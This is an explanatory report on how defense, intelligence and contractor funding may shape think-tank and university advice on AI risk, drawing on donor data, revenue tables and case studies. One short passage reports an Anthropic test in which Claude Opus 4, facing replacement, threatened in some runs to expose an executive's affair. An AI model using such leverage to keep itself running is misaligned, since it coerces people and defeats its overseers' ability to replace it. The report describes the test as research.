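# National-security funding and the framing of AI risk as geopolitical competition

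## The question, the risks being ranked and the funders

Governments often turn to think tanks and university research centers for advice on artificial intelligence. Security funding, meaning money from defense or intelligence agencies or from companies that sell to them, pays for some of that advice. Some critics suspect that this money leads the experts who receive it to worry more than they otherwise would about China's AI, and less about AI that escapes human control or does harm at home. Nobody appears to have measured this effect directly for AI, so the evidence comes from funding records, publications, surveys and research on funders in other fields.

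A congressional hearing on June 25, 2025 illustrates the disagreement. In the transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), members ask two witnesses about "red lines" in AI. Thomas Mahnken, president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense think tank, pointed to the Chinese military, which might let algorithms make decisions that American commanders leave to people. He later said his "primary concern" was that China's leaders would overrate what AI could do for them and blunder into a war. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, drew the line at AI systems able to build their own successors. Both questions were about China, but Beall, asked what the Chinese must not be allowed to do, described a danger that would exist in any country.

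The two organizations have different kinds of funders. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' list of sponsors from the past five years includes several Pentagon offices, the US Air Force and Navy, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, the defense ministries of Taiwan and Japan, and private foundations. Starr's 2025 funding appeal, *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, put that group's lobbying income over the previous twelve months at $629,000, with another $125,000 pledged, all from individuals.

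Funding could explain part of the contrast. It keeps both organizations open and so helps determine which experts a committee can invite, but it explains their answers less well. Beall had been the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and at the hearing urged tighter limits on chip sales to China and faster adoption of AI by the military, much as a defense think tank might. In April 2026, still with the same employer, Beall warned lawmakers that the country could lose its competitive edge, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). The third witness in 2025, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, had both worries, telling the committee that America had to win the race and get safety right. The committee also influenced the result, since its whole remit is competition with China.

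### Four kinds of risk

Rival-capability risk is the danger that an adversary state gains more powerful AI, or uses AI to do harm. Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, warned that the United States could fail if it slowed down out of fear and let China overtake it. A year later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. In the same report Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said even a small lead might matter, because a country whose model finds security holes six days early can repair its own systems, while a rival with the same head start can attack them.

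Racing hazard is the danger that competition makes developers or states cut back on safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares it to the nuclear arms race. Each country or company feels it must build quickly to survive. Doing so may serve its own short-term interest, but they all end up worse off than if everyone had held back.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Clark gave the committee an example from Anthropic's testing. Researchers had the company's model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that an executive, who was having an affair, would soon replace it with another system. In some runs the model threatened to expose the affair. Clark stressed that this was an extreme experimental setup and that nobody had seen such behavior in the real world. The test did not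 amount to loss of control, in which AI operates outside human control and people cannot readily regain it, because the researchers could end the test at any time. Misalignment is one route to loss of control, so it makes sense to rank the two together.

Domestic harms are harms within the expert's own country, such as discrimination, surveillance, job loss and concentrated corporate power. None of the three witnesses mentioned job losses in their opening remarks. Representatives Shontel Brown and Ro Khanna later asked what would happen to displaced workers and to graduates looking for a first job.

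The categories overlap in some cases. Representative Jill Tokuda asked the witnesses whether China or Russia might lose control of their own advanced systems. That danger would result from a failure of control in a rival state, so two careful researchers could classify the same answer differently.

### Two meanings of "race"

An expert who lists "the AI race" as a top risk may fear that a rival will win it (rival-capability risk) or that racing is itself dangerous (racing hazard). These fears tend to call for opposite policies. Experts worried about a rival winning have reason to favor faster development, lighter domestic rules and denying the rival advanced chips, while those worried about racing have reason to favor more testing before release and agreements with the rival.

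The race framing describes AI policy chiefly as a contest between states that one side must win, and much public talk of a race carries the fear of losing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows how easily this framing becomes an argument against regulation. When policymakers treat leadership in AI as a matter of national survival, a safety rule that slows development even slightly looks like a concession to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the framing may help produce the race it describes, because even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start once the idea takes hold. If so, acting on the fear of losing makes the racing hazard worse.

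A person can hold both fears without contradiction. Beall (2025) does so in written testimony that distinguishes two races. Beall says America can win the race with China for commercial and military advantage, but that the race toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, "cannot be won – only survived" and might call for a treaty.

The ambiguity matters most when someone tries to count opinions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, and "competitive dynamics" ranked among the five most severe. The survey described this risk as developers or "state-like actors" rushing for an advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems. That description covers only racing hazard, so the ranking should not be read as evidence that experts fear China. The list had no item for a rival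 state getting ahead. An expert with that worry could express it only indirectly, for instance through the item on weapons and cyberattacks, which does not distinguish between attackers.

Institutional documents can be just as hard to sort. *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a research program that covers misalignment and loss of control, "systemic risks from U.S.-China AI competition", and ways to preserve American advantage in computing hardware. The program includes both meanings of "race". It is funded by Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and is the main philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, so this is also a case where the type of funder does not neatly predict the topic.

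### The institutions and their money

A think tank, such as CSBA, is an organization, usually nonprofit, that produces research meant to inform policy. The AI Policy Network is closer to an advocacy group, since US tax law lets organizations of its type lobby far more freely than a charity can. A university center, such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a research unit inside a university. Its staff may depend on outside grants even where the professors around them do not.

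A university, nonprofit or company runs each federally funded research and development center, and a government agency sponsors it to meet a long-term research need. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, the center gets access to sensitive government data beyond what an ordinary contractor would see. In return, it must work in the public interest "with objectivity and independence" and stay free of organizational conflicts of interest. The regulation also limits each sponsoring agreement to five years, renewable after a review. This gives researchers more security than a string of short contracts would, though the center still needs its sponsor to renew.

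Money reaches these institutions in several forms:

- Under a contract for a set task, the funder buys an answer to a question, often one it has written itself.
- A project grant supports a particular piece of work, which the researchers may have proposed.
- An unrestricted gift, also called core or institutional funding, goes to the organization to spend as it sees fit.
- Corporate membership is a regular fee from a company, typically in exchange for briefings and invitations to events.

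Experts have the most freedom under an unrestricted gift and the least under a contract written by the funder. On Think Tanks' *Undue influence* (2014), which deals mainly with developing countries, ranks the forms of funding in roughly this order. With an institutional grant, the think tank follows its own plans. A project grant ties the money to an agreed purpose but can leave the researchers their intellectual autonomy. Under a consultancy contract, the think tank answers the funder's questions and may face limits on publication, unless it negotiates good terms. Corporate membership is harder to rank because the company may not set a research question but can decline to renew if it dislikes what it reads.

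Some people who study think tanks say that how a think tank is funded matters more than who funds it. A speaker made that claim in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), the transcript of a public event, and reported that a fifth of think tanks worldwide get at least 80 percent of their income from a single donor. On Think Tanks' *The price of independence* also warns that short-term project money confines research to the donor's priorities. The usual remedy is to have many donors, though the same article cites a warning that a long donor list can hide a conflict of interest.

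This view is partly self-interested. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Debate Over Foreign Funding of U.S. Think Tanks* (2014) criticizes donors who give only "micro grants" for single projects, and a think tank benefits from money without conditions. Still, the mechanism is plausible. The LSE Impact Blog (2017) quotes Anne-Marie Slaughter, then president of the think tank New America, explaining that its researchers' salaries come from grants, not from the institution. A researcher in that position cannot easily drop a topic that funders like. A list of sponsors alone therefore reveals little. CSBA's list has more than fifty names but does not give amounts or separate those who paid for a particular study from those who gave general support.

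### Three explanations for a link

If experts with security funding do turn out to rank rival states higher than other experts do, this could happen in three broad ways, and more than one may apply.

An influence effect is a change that the funding causes in what an expert says or studies. Self-censorship, which the Quincy Institute raises as a concern about special-interest money, would count even if the funder gave no instruction.

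In a selection effect, funders choose or attract people who already hold certain views. The AI Policy Network's appeal is a fairly clear example. Starr told potential donors that the group focused more on loss of control than on "current harms", and a donor who thought such work was underfunded then gave $100,000, so nobody had to change their mind. Selection can still tilt a whole field, through what some call perspective filtering, if the funders with the most money all favor the same views.

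The remaining possibility is that a common cause, such as training or a career in government, leads to both the funding and the views. CSBA describes its staff as veterans and former officials of the Defense Department, the State Department and the National Security Council. Such people would probably think hard about China whoever paid them. Access to secret information could also be a common cause, but its effect is hard to separate from that of funding because federally funded centers receive the money and the sensitive data together. If the data show a grave threat from China, the funded experts are better informed than their critics, but outsiders cannot check what the data show.

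An invented example shows why a correlation cannot settle the matter. Take 200 analysts, half of them with security funding. Among the funded, 70 rank rival-capability risk first; among the others, 40 do. Influence could produce these figures if 40 in each group held the view to begin with and the funding won over another 30. So could selection, if 110 of the 200 held the view all along and funders happened to hire 70 of them. A common cause could do it too. Let 80 percent of former officials hold the view and 30 percent of everyone else, with funding making no difference to either:

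| Analysts ranking rival-capability risk first | With security funding | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Everyone else | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| Total | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The totals are the same in all three cases, but withdrawing the money would have different effects. If the funding changed analysts' opinions, up to 30 of them might drift back to their earlier view. If funders selected analysts for opinions they already held, all 110 would keep their views, though some of the 70 would lose the jobs from which they advise the government. If the cause is a career in government, the former officials would take their view of China to their next employer.

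## How much defense, intelligence and contractor money reaches think tanks and universities

The fullest public count of security funding at American think tanks comes from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for a less militarized US foreign policy. Two of its researchers, Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout, built the Think Tank Funding Tracker, a free database that opened in 2025. Their *Big Ideas and Big Money* reports that 50 leading think tanks received at least $34.7 million from large defense companies between 2019 and 2023, and at least $1.49 billion from the US government. About $1.4 billion of the government money went to the RAND Corporation, which does much of its research under contract. The tracker counts funding for all of a think tank's work, so it cannot show how much pays for work on AI.

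### How the tracker counts

Freeman and Cleveland-Stout started from a published ranking of influential think tanks, replaced the foreign ones with American institutes that work on foreign policy, and went through each one's published donor lists and annual reports. They recorded funding from foreign governments, the US government and "Pentagon contractors". The contractors are the 100 largest defense companies by revenue plus nine other firms, including Palantir, IBM and McKinsey, that reportedly hold classified or intelligence contracts or give heavily to think tanks.

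Most think tanks publish a range for each gift, and the tracker uses the bottom of the range, so its totals can be far below what donors gave. CNAS's donor list for the year to September 2024 puts Boeing, Booz Allen Hamilton, Leidos, Lockheed Martin and RTX in the band from $100,000 to $249,999. The tracker counts these five gifts as $500,000 in total, but the companies may have given nearly $1.25 million. Northrop Grumman is in the top band, "$500,000 and above", which has no upper limit.

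Government money may be even harder to measure from donor lists. The Think Tank Funding Tracker lists at least $8.1 million from the US government to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on international affairs, over the five years to 2023. According to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 363768* (2025), the council spent $5.91 million in federal awards in 2024. Either its federal support rose steeply or the tracker's minimum figure leaves out a large share of it.

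Three think tanks took about three-fifths of the contractor money in 2019–2023. The Atlantic Council received at least $10.3 million, CNAS $6.7 million and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) $4.1 million. Northrop Grumman was the largest contractor donor, with $5.6 million. Foreign governments gave the 50 think tanks more than $110 million, over three times as much as the contractors, and some of that came from defense ministries.

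Quincy later extended the tracker to 75 think tanks. For 2024 it found $7 million from contractors, according to *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, an article in Quincy's own magazine, Responsible Statecraft. The earlier total also averaged about $7 million a year, so adding 25 think tanks hardly raised the annual sum. One reason may be that 30 of the 75 disclose nothing about their donors.

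The Quincy Institute has a stake in how people read these numbers because it promotes ideas meant to move the United States away from endless war. It chose its donor categories partly because it thinks contractors and many foreign governments benefit from a militarized policy. Freeman held strong views on the subject well before the tracker existed. While at another institute that refuses military money, Freeman told The Intercept (2021) that it was "not surprising" that think tanks receiving Pentagon money praised the Pentagon. George Soros's and Charles Koch's foundations helped start Quincy in 2019, but the tracker has no category for private foundations, so it leaves out gifts like theirs.

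Freeman and Cleveland-Stout write that none of their data implies causation. The Quincy Institute was less careful in a 2026 press release, *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, which suggested that the funding "might explain" why so many think tanks backed the war. The sums are more trustworthy than that inference because they come from the think tanks' own lists and anyone can add them up again.

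### Contractor money as a share of revenue

A few million dollars means little without knowing how large the recipient is. Tax filings give each think tank's total revenue, and ProPublica's *Atlantic Council Of The U S Inc* and ProPublica's *Center For New American Security Inc* list them year by year. The Atlantic Council took in $267.3 million over 2019–2023 and CNAS $69.2 million. Dividing the tracker's minimum figures by revenue gives these shares:

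| Think tank | From contractors, 2019–2023 | Share of revenue | From contractors, 2024 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | $10.27 million | 3.8% | $2.53 million | 3.6% |
| CNAS | $6.67 million | 9.6% | $1.42 million | 10.1% |

The Atlantic Council gets more contractor money than any other think tank in the tracker but depends on it much less than CNAS does. By a rough estimate, CSIS depends on it even less. CSIS's *Corporations* lists General Atomics, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX at $250,000 or more each, for a total of at least $1.25 million. Impala's *Center for Strategic and International Studies* puts the organization's 2024 revenue at $59.8 million, so those five companies supply at least 2 percent. The donations and revenue may not cover exactly the same year, because CSIS's *Our Donors* dates the current lists to fiscal 2025.

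The tracker's data on CSIS may also be incomplete. CSIS had averaged more than $800,000 a year before 2024, but it is not in the top three of Quincy's 2024 ranking, where the Aspen Institute is third with $625,000. The contractors may have given CSIS less in 2024 and then more in 2025, or the tracker may have lacked CSIS's amounts for 2024.

These shares also depend on which companies count as contractors. Amazon and Microsoft each gave CNAS at least $500,000 in fiscal 2024, and both sell cloud computing to the Pentagon. The tracker evidently leaves them out of its $1.42 million total. Northrop Grumman and the five companies in the $100,000 band already account for $1 million of that, so adding either Amazon or Microsoft would exceed the total.

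Security funding, which here includes money from any company that sells to defense or intelligence agencies, is therefore a larger share of CNAS's income than the table shows. Three Pentagon offices gave at least $850,000, directly or through a contractor, which brings the share to about 16 percent. Amazon, its cloud division, Microsoft and Google gave at least another $1.35 million, which raises it to about 26 percent.

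Whether to include the technology companies is a judgment call. They would care about AI rules even if they sold nothing to the military, and they would have commercial reasons to welcome a think tank's warnings against slowing American AI. A missile maker has a weaker interest in that debate. It gains from a larger defense budget, and fear of either China's AI or its navy might help to justify one.

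### Why a small share can still matter

Even 4 or 10 percent of revenue can matter to a think tank that spends nearly all it receives. In fiscal 2024 CNAS took in $260,715 more than it spent, so losing Northrop Grumman's gift alone would have produced a deficit. The Atlantic Council spent $7.7 million more than it received in 2023. Managers in that position have a reason to keep every large donor happy, and some think-tank staff have told researchers that they censor themselves with funders in mind.

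The money may also be concentrated in one program. A think tank with revenue of $14 million might run seven programs that each cost $2 million. If contractors give $1.4 million and the managers spread it evenly, every program depends on them for 10 percent of its budget. If it all goes to the program on military technology, that program depends on them for 70 percent, and its director would have to lay off most of the staff if the contractors stopped giving. In both cases, contractors provide 10 percent of the think tank's total revenue.

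However, CNAS held net assets of $24.6 million at the end of that year, more than it spends in a year and a half, so it could survive losing an offended donor if it were free to spend those reserves. Its many funders also want different things. They include the Carnegie Corporation, Open Philanthropy, oil companies, chipmakers and the governments of several allies. CNAS says that it keeps sole editorial control and takes no institutional positions. A donor group's share of revenue shows how much a think tank might lose by annoying that group, but not whether anyone acted on that risk.

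In 2026 the Defense Department announced that it would limit its institutional ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*. Figures from 2024 may therefore overstate what the Pentagon now gives some of them.

### RAND's contracts

RAND's income from the government is far larger than all of these gifts, but it pays for research rather than being donated. RAND operates four federally funded research and development centers, which are long-term research units sponsored by agencies. The Defense Department sponsors three of them and the Department of Homeland Security sponsors one. GovConWire's *RAND Receives $417M DOD Policy Research Support Contract* describes a deal worth up to $417 million over five years for one of the centers, the National Defense Research Institute, to study subjects such as weapons buying,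 cyber operations, intelligence and international security.

The Defense Department probably didn't provide all of the $1.4 billion, although Quincy's wording suggests it did. In fiscal 2022, RAND received $55.7 million of its $356.2 million in total revenue from the Department of Health and Human Services and related agencies, according to InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation*. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a ranking of government contractors, attributes $171.0 million of RAND's $262.9 million in contract revenue, or 65 percent, to defense. If that share also held in 2019–2023, defense agencies paid RAND about $900 million over the five years. Even so, the $171.0 million RAND received for defense work in one year is about 24 times what contractors gave to all 75 think tanks in 2024.

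Without RAND, the government total is under $90 million. More than half of that, $51.7 million, went to the Wilson Center, which Congress set up and long supported with a dedicated appropriation. The other eight think tanks in the tracker's top ten for government money received a combined $36 million or so, close to what contractors gave.

A contract and a gift create different pressures. When the Air Force pays RAND to find out whether a weapon would work in a war, it bears the consequences of a wrong answer, so a flattering report could do it serious harm. A company that donates to a think tank may want access to officials, or respectable experts who argue in public for things it sells, and it usually doesn't need a study for its own decisions. RAND also refuses funds from firms whose main business is supplying the Defense Department, which removes the conflict of interest that Quincy worries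 about most.

Contracts are most likely to skew research through the choice of question. RAND says requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its research topics. According to RAND's *About NSRD*, the agenda of its national security division follows the Defense Department's priorities, which include preparing for war between great powers and dealing with the security implications of new technology. An analyst there could be candid about Chinese AI and never be asked to study how algorithms treat job applicants. Funding would then filter which perspectives appear in the research without putting any pressure on the analyst's conclusions. Other parts of RAND work for health agencies and private foundations, including Coefficient Giving, so this narrowing applies more to the division than to RAND as a whole.

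### Universities

The Defense Department is the largest supporter of federally funded research and development and accounted for half of it in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Universities share that money with companies and government laboratories. Basic research, the category closest to what university departments do, received $2.63 billion that year, less than 2 percent of the department's $148.1 billion research, development and testing budget. *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*, a table from NCSES, the federal statistics agency for science, lists these figures and a proposed cut in basic research to $2.07 billion in 2026.

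The $2.63 billion is less than 2 percent of the Pentagon's research budget, but it is still hundreds of times what contractors give to think tanks in a year. It covers every science from oceanography to materials, and the table does not separate universities from other recipients or computer science from other fields. The table can therefore support the claim that defense money is important to American science, but it does not show how much computer scientists depend on that money.

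The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds much of the Pentagon's AI research, paying companies and universities for risky, long-range projects. NCSES lists DARPA's research and development funding across all fields at between $4.1 billion and $4.4 billion in recent budget figures. DARPA's counterpart in the intelligence agencies is the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). Both have run programs that bear directly on AI reliability. DARPA's Explainable AI program paid university teams to make the reasoning of machine-learning systems easier to follow, and IARPA's TrojAI program looked for ways to detect hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in a model. Defense money can support technical work that also matters for misalignment, even when the funder's motive is to protect its own systems from an enemy.

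Some universities also run laboratories for the military. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology operates Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon operates the Software Engineering Institute, and Johns Hopkins operates the Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratories have their own staff and do classified work. Their budgets can make a university look heavily dependent on the Pentagon, even though a professor in its computer-science department may receive none of the money.

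University research centers that work on policy probably matter more for advice on AI policy than either the laboratories or the grants for technical work. These centers exist to advise officials, while a professor with a grant to improve image recognition does not have to give an opinion about China. The centers often combine money from several kinds of funder. FSI (2026), a security research initiative at Arizona State University, reports that its staff sent over two dozen proposals to foundations and government agencies in 2024, and that its faculty and fellows became leaders or co-leaders of projects with $28.5 million in new funding. That total does not show how much came from each kind of funder.

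In its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes its approach as independent of government and funders. CSET also appears on CNAS's donor list at between $100,000 and $249,999, next to Lockheed Martin and Nvidia. Tracing that gift to its origin would require finding out who had paid CSET, and for what.

### What the records leave out

The most obvious gap in the funding record is that many think tanks don't disclose their donors. The American Enterprise Institute publishes no donor list, but a moderator at one of its events thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support. Between 2021 and 2024, 34 percent of the think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee came from organizations that reveal almost nothing about their donors. Even think tanks that publish donor lists can accept anonymous gifts.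 In 2023, anonymous gifts to the 50 think tanks came to at least $14 million, about twice the yearly total from contractors. Some of that money has nothing to do with defense. The Brookings Institution, for example, says it never grants anonymity to companies or governments. In a survey that Responsible Statecraft cites, 35 percent of North American think tanks disclosed their funding, compared with 67 percent in Asia. A disclosure law would help only if it required think tanks to report the amount and purpose of each gift as well as the donor's name.

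Even good donor lists don't show what the money is for. CNAS names its funders but does not match them to its programs, so an outsider cannot tell whether Northrop Grumman's money supports research on AI, a conference on Europe or office rent. The route the money takes can also be unclear. One of the Pentagon gifts on the list, from an office that studies Russia, reached CNAS through the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls.

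Intelligence money is even harder to trace. RAND lists defense intelligence agencies among the sponsors of its National Defense Research Institute, but the tracker's $1.4 billion figure for RAND combines funding from the whole US government, so it does not show what those agencies paid. When a study is classified, outsiders cannot compare what the sponsor asked with what the researchers found, even if the contract is public.

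Defense contractors can also gain influence through positions at a think tank rather than donations. James Taiclet, the chief executive of Lockheed Martin, sits on the board of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). CFR's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names him as a co-chair of its task force on economic security, which produced a consensus report. A donations database records any money Lockheed Martin gave the council, but not this role.

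Venture capital is perhaps the most important gap for AI, because many of the companies that sell it to the military are young and privately owned. An investor in such a company profits if the Pentagon buys more AI, but may donate as an individual or through a fund that no list of large defense companies would include. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who has invested in military technology, gave CNAS between $250,000 and $499,999 in fiscal 2024, and CNAS lists him as an individual. The Ronald Reagan Institute's *Our Supporters* lists the venture firm Eclipse and start-ups such as Hadrian and Onebrief alongside Boeing and Lockheed Martin, without any amounts. Researchers would need to know what each donor owns to count this money, and think tanks do not publish that information.

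## How a funder can shape what experts say

Donor lists show who funds a think tank, but not how the funding affects its work. The closest study of those effects comes from a neighboring field, nuclear-weapons policy. In *No such thing as a free donation*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined the donor lists of 45 leading think tanks and interviewed 13 people who had given such funding or worked for organizations that depended on it. They concluded that donors rarely force analysts to change their conclusions, and have more influence by deciding which analysts get paid.

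### Donors with a stake in nuclear weapons

Egeland and Pelopidas took the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defense think tanks from a University of Pennsylvania ranking for 2017, 53 in all without duplicates. They dropped seven that published too little about their donors and one, Transparency International, that works on corruption. They searched the donor lists of the remaining 45 for companies that build or maintain nuclear weapons and for governments whose security strategy relies on nuclear deterrence. They counted 39 such governments, including countries like Norway that have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's.

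Of the 45 think tanks, 58 percent listed money from the companies and 91 percent from the governments. The article states that every think tank had at least one such donor, but its percentages work out to about 42 of the 45. Lockheed Martin gave to 14. Some think tanks got nearly all their income from these donors and others very little, and the lists rarely showed whether any of the money paid for work on nuclear weapons.

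The interviews took place in 2020 and 2021. Nine were with current or former think-tank staff, and four with people who had managed grants for governments, a defense contractor or a foundation. The contractor's grant manager hoped that recipients would hesitate to contradict the company, and had little interest in their research. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry called the power to refuse future grants the ministry's "main deterrent" against criticism. A third, who had worked for the defense ministry of a nuclear-armed state, called funding potential critics "a good option" for a government that wants no debate.

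This is probably the strongest evidence in the study, because grant managers have little reason to invent unflattering motives for their own employers. It shows what some donors wanted but not whether they got it. The interviewees said other donors mainly wanted prestige or a place to meet officials.

### Censorship and self-censorship

Censorship means that a donor, or a manager with the donor in mind, stops or alters a piece of work. Egeland and Pelopidas judge it rare, though their interviewees described several cases. One senior researcher resigned after a director canceled their project and blamed pressure from its main funder. The same donor had earlier got the think tank to call off an event. Another interviewee's think tank went bankrupt when its largest donor, a government, suddenly withdrew. The interviewee was sure the donor withdrew because of the think tank's critical work on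 deterrence. At a third institution, colleagues advised an analyst to write about terrorists instead of government militarism.

Press coverage made this sound more common than the study did. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) summed up the research as showing that the nuclear industry "works to censor its critics".

When analysts censor themselves, the donor doesn't have to do anything. An analyst knows who pays, guesses what that donor would dislike, and softens a sentence or picks another topic. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted doing this. One of them, asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would object, replied "all the time". Since analysts more often drop topics than change their findings, a reader could check every claim in a report and still not notice the self-censorship.

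### Perspective filtering

Egeland and Pelopidas consider perspective filtering the most important of the three channels. Funders tilt a field this way when they choose which questions and groups to support. Their choices can determine which analysts find work, which teams grow and which institutions survive. Egeland and Pelopidas cite historical research on NATO administrators who decided in the 1980s that nuclear winter was no longer a scientific subject worth sponsoring. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet after a nuclear war, and scientists had not yet settled how serious the danger was. The administrators could decline to fund more research without disputing anyone's results.

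Donors can also influence which views a think tank presents by paying for new staff, even if its existing scholars go on writing as before. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) pledged $20 million to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, for 2016 and 2017. According to Daily Sabah's *UAE made secret 'contribution' to the Middle East Institute* (2017), a leaked document showed that the money was meant to help the institute "augment its scholar roster" with experts who would counter "misperceptions" about the region.

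An invented example shows how strong the effect can become. Suppose 100 analysts of AI policy depend on grants. Half rank rival states as the greatest risk and half rank misalignment first. In each funding round, funders renew 80 percent of the grants to analysts worried about rivals and 50 percent of the grants to those worried about misalignment. Nobody changes their mind, and nobody new arrives. The average results are:

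| Funding round | Rank rivals first | Rank misalignment first | Share ranking rivals first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After round 1 | 40 | 25 | 62% |
| After round 2 | 32 | 12.5 | 72% |
| After round 3 | 25.6 | 6.25 | 80% |

Each round multiplies the ratio between the camps by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so after three rounds it is about four to one. A government that consulted only the remaining 32 analysts would find something close to a consensus, even though opinion among all 100, including the 68 who lost their grants, is evenly split.

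The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If funders renewed 70 percent of the grants to analysts worried about misalignment, the share ranking rivals first would reach only 60 percent after three rounds. New recruits also weaken the effect. If employers filled every vacancy with equal numbers from each camp, the share would be about 66 percent after three rounds and would level off near 71 percent. Nobody seems to have measured how real renewal rates vary with analysts' opinions, so the example shows only that a modest preference among funders can produce a large majority among the experts they fund.

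### The drone study that the UAE paid for

Hacked emails document one payment to CNAS from proposal to publication. The money came from the UAE's embassy in Washington, so it was not strictly security funding, but CNAS also advises the US government on AI. The UAE wanted American armed drones, but the United States had blocked some sales under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 35-nation agreement on missile exports that also covers large drones.

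In June 2016 Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official who co-founded and ran CNAS, sent the UAE's ambassador a proposal for a study of what the country would gain and lose by joining the agreement. She asked whether this was what he "had in mind", according to The Intercept's *Hacked Emails Show UAE Building Close Relationship With D.C. Think Tanks* (2017). CNAS billed the embassy $250,000 in July and delivered the private study the following February. In May 2017 the ambassador thanked CNAS and predicted that the report would "help push the debate in the right direction". He added that some drone makers wanted a similar conclusion.

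A month later CNAS published *Drone Proliferation* (Catalano Ewers, Fish and colleagues, 2017), a paper on the same subject for the new administration. It recommended looser limits on drone exports to close partners. It argued that American restraint was sending customers to China, and listed the UAE among the countries that had bought Chinese armed drones. The acknowledgements name no funder.

CNAS confirmed to The Intercept that it had received the payment. Its spokesman said that the research had also supported an existing project on drones, that the conclusions were the scholars' own, and that CNAS listed the UAE as a donor on its website and in testimony to Congress. The dates support the claim that the project already existed. Sayler (2015), *A World of Proliferated Drones*, was a primer for the same project written a year before Flournoy's proposal, and CNAS says it took no UAE money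 until 2016, so the UAE did not create CNAS's interest in drones. The 2017 paper also called for conditions on how buyers use the drones and for more openness about American strikes, neither of which obviously favored the UAE.

The emails show that the donor approved the question in advance, read the private study months before the public paper came out, and valued it as support for a policy he already wanted. All of this could have happened even if everyone at CNAS believed what they wrote. Inkstick's *Think tanks under the foreign influence* treats the exchange as an example of what foreign money does to think tanks' work. The emails don't fully support that reading, because nobody knows what CNAS's analysts would have recommended without the $250,000, and the hackers chose which messages to release.

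### Clearances, access and careers

Security work creates other pressures, some of which would remain even if a think tank returned all its defense funding. Governments keep much of the evidence about rival states secret and decide who may see it. The historian Naomi Oreskes studied how such rules affected American oceanography, which depended heavily on the US Navy from the Second World War onward. Watkins and Ohnesorge write in *Science on a Mission*, a review of Oreskes's book, that only US citizens could get a clearance and that cleared scientists could not discuss their data freely with anyone who lacked one. Some published deliberately blurred maps of the seafloor to get around the rules. Oreskes argues that the secrecy delayed the acceptance of plate tectonics. Jouvenet (2022) explains in *L'océan sous surveillance* that the geologists best able to interpret the data could not see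 it.

Secrecy could distort debate about AI in a similar way, since outsiders cannot check what classified reports on China contain. Anyone who needs a clearance to do their job also has a reason to stay on good terms with the agencies that grant it.

Access to officials is valuable too. Think tanks sell donors a chance to meet policymakers, so they need policymakers to keep turning up. Governments also offer experts access to their own leaders. The Intercept reported that in 2017 the UAE planned to spend an estimated $150,000 on business-class flights for a group of American think-tank experts. An embassy official wrote in an email that many of the guests had held senior government jobs and "continue to inform policymakers". The guests were due to meet the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, but the list of participants included no dissidents or human-rights lawyers.

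Many security experts also move back and forth between government and think tanks. Of the five people who wrote the CNAS drone paper, one had come from the White House's National Security Council staff, and three had worked or interned at the Pentagon. When Flournoy signed the invoice, many people in Washington expected Hillary Clinton to win the presidency and appoint Flournoy secretary of defense. Analysts who hope to return to government may avoid opinions that would count against them there, whoever pays their current salary. But former officials know how decisions get made, and a think tank that refused to hire them would probably give worse advice.

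Outside work can create a more direct financial interest. During the Cold War, many academic physicists more than doubled their salaries by consulting for the Defense Department in the summer, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022). The historian Benjamin Wilson argues that the scientists who advised the government on the arms race were also developing the weapons, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his book, *Strange Stability*. The Harvard Gazette's article on the book, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), says these advisers supported arms control but ended up hampering disarmament. They defended large arsenals as a deterrent, which suited the people who built the weapons.

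### Did military money redirect American physics?

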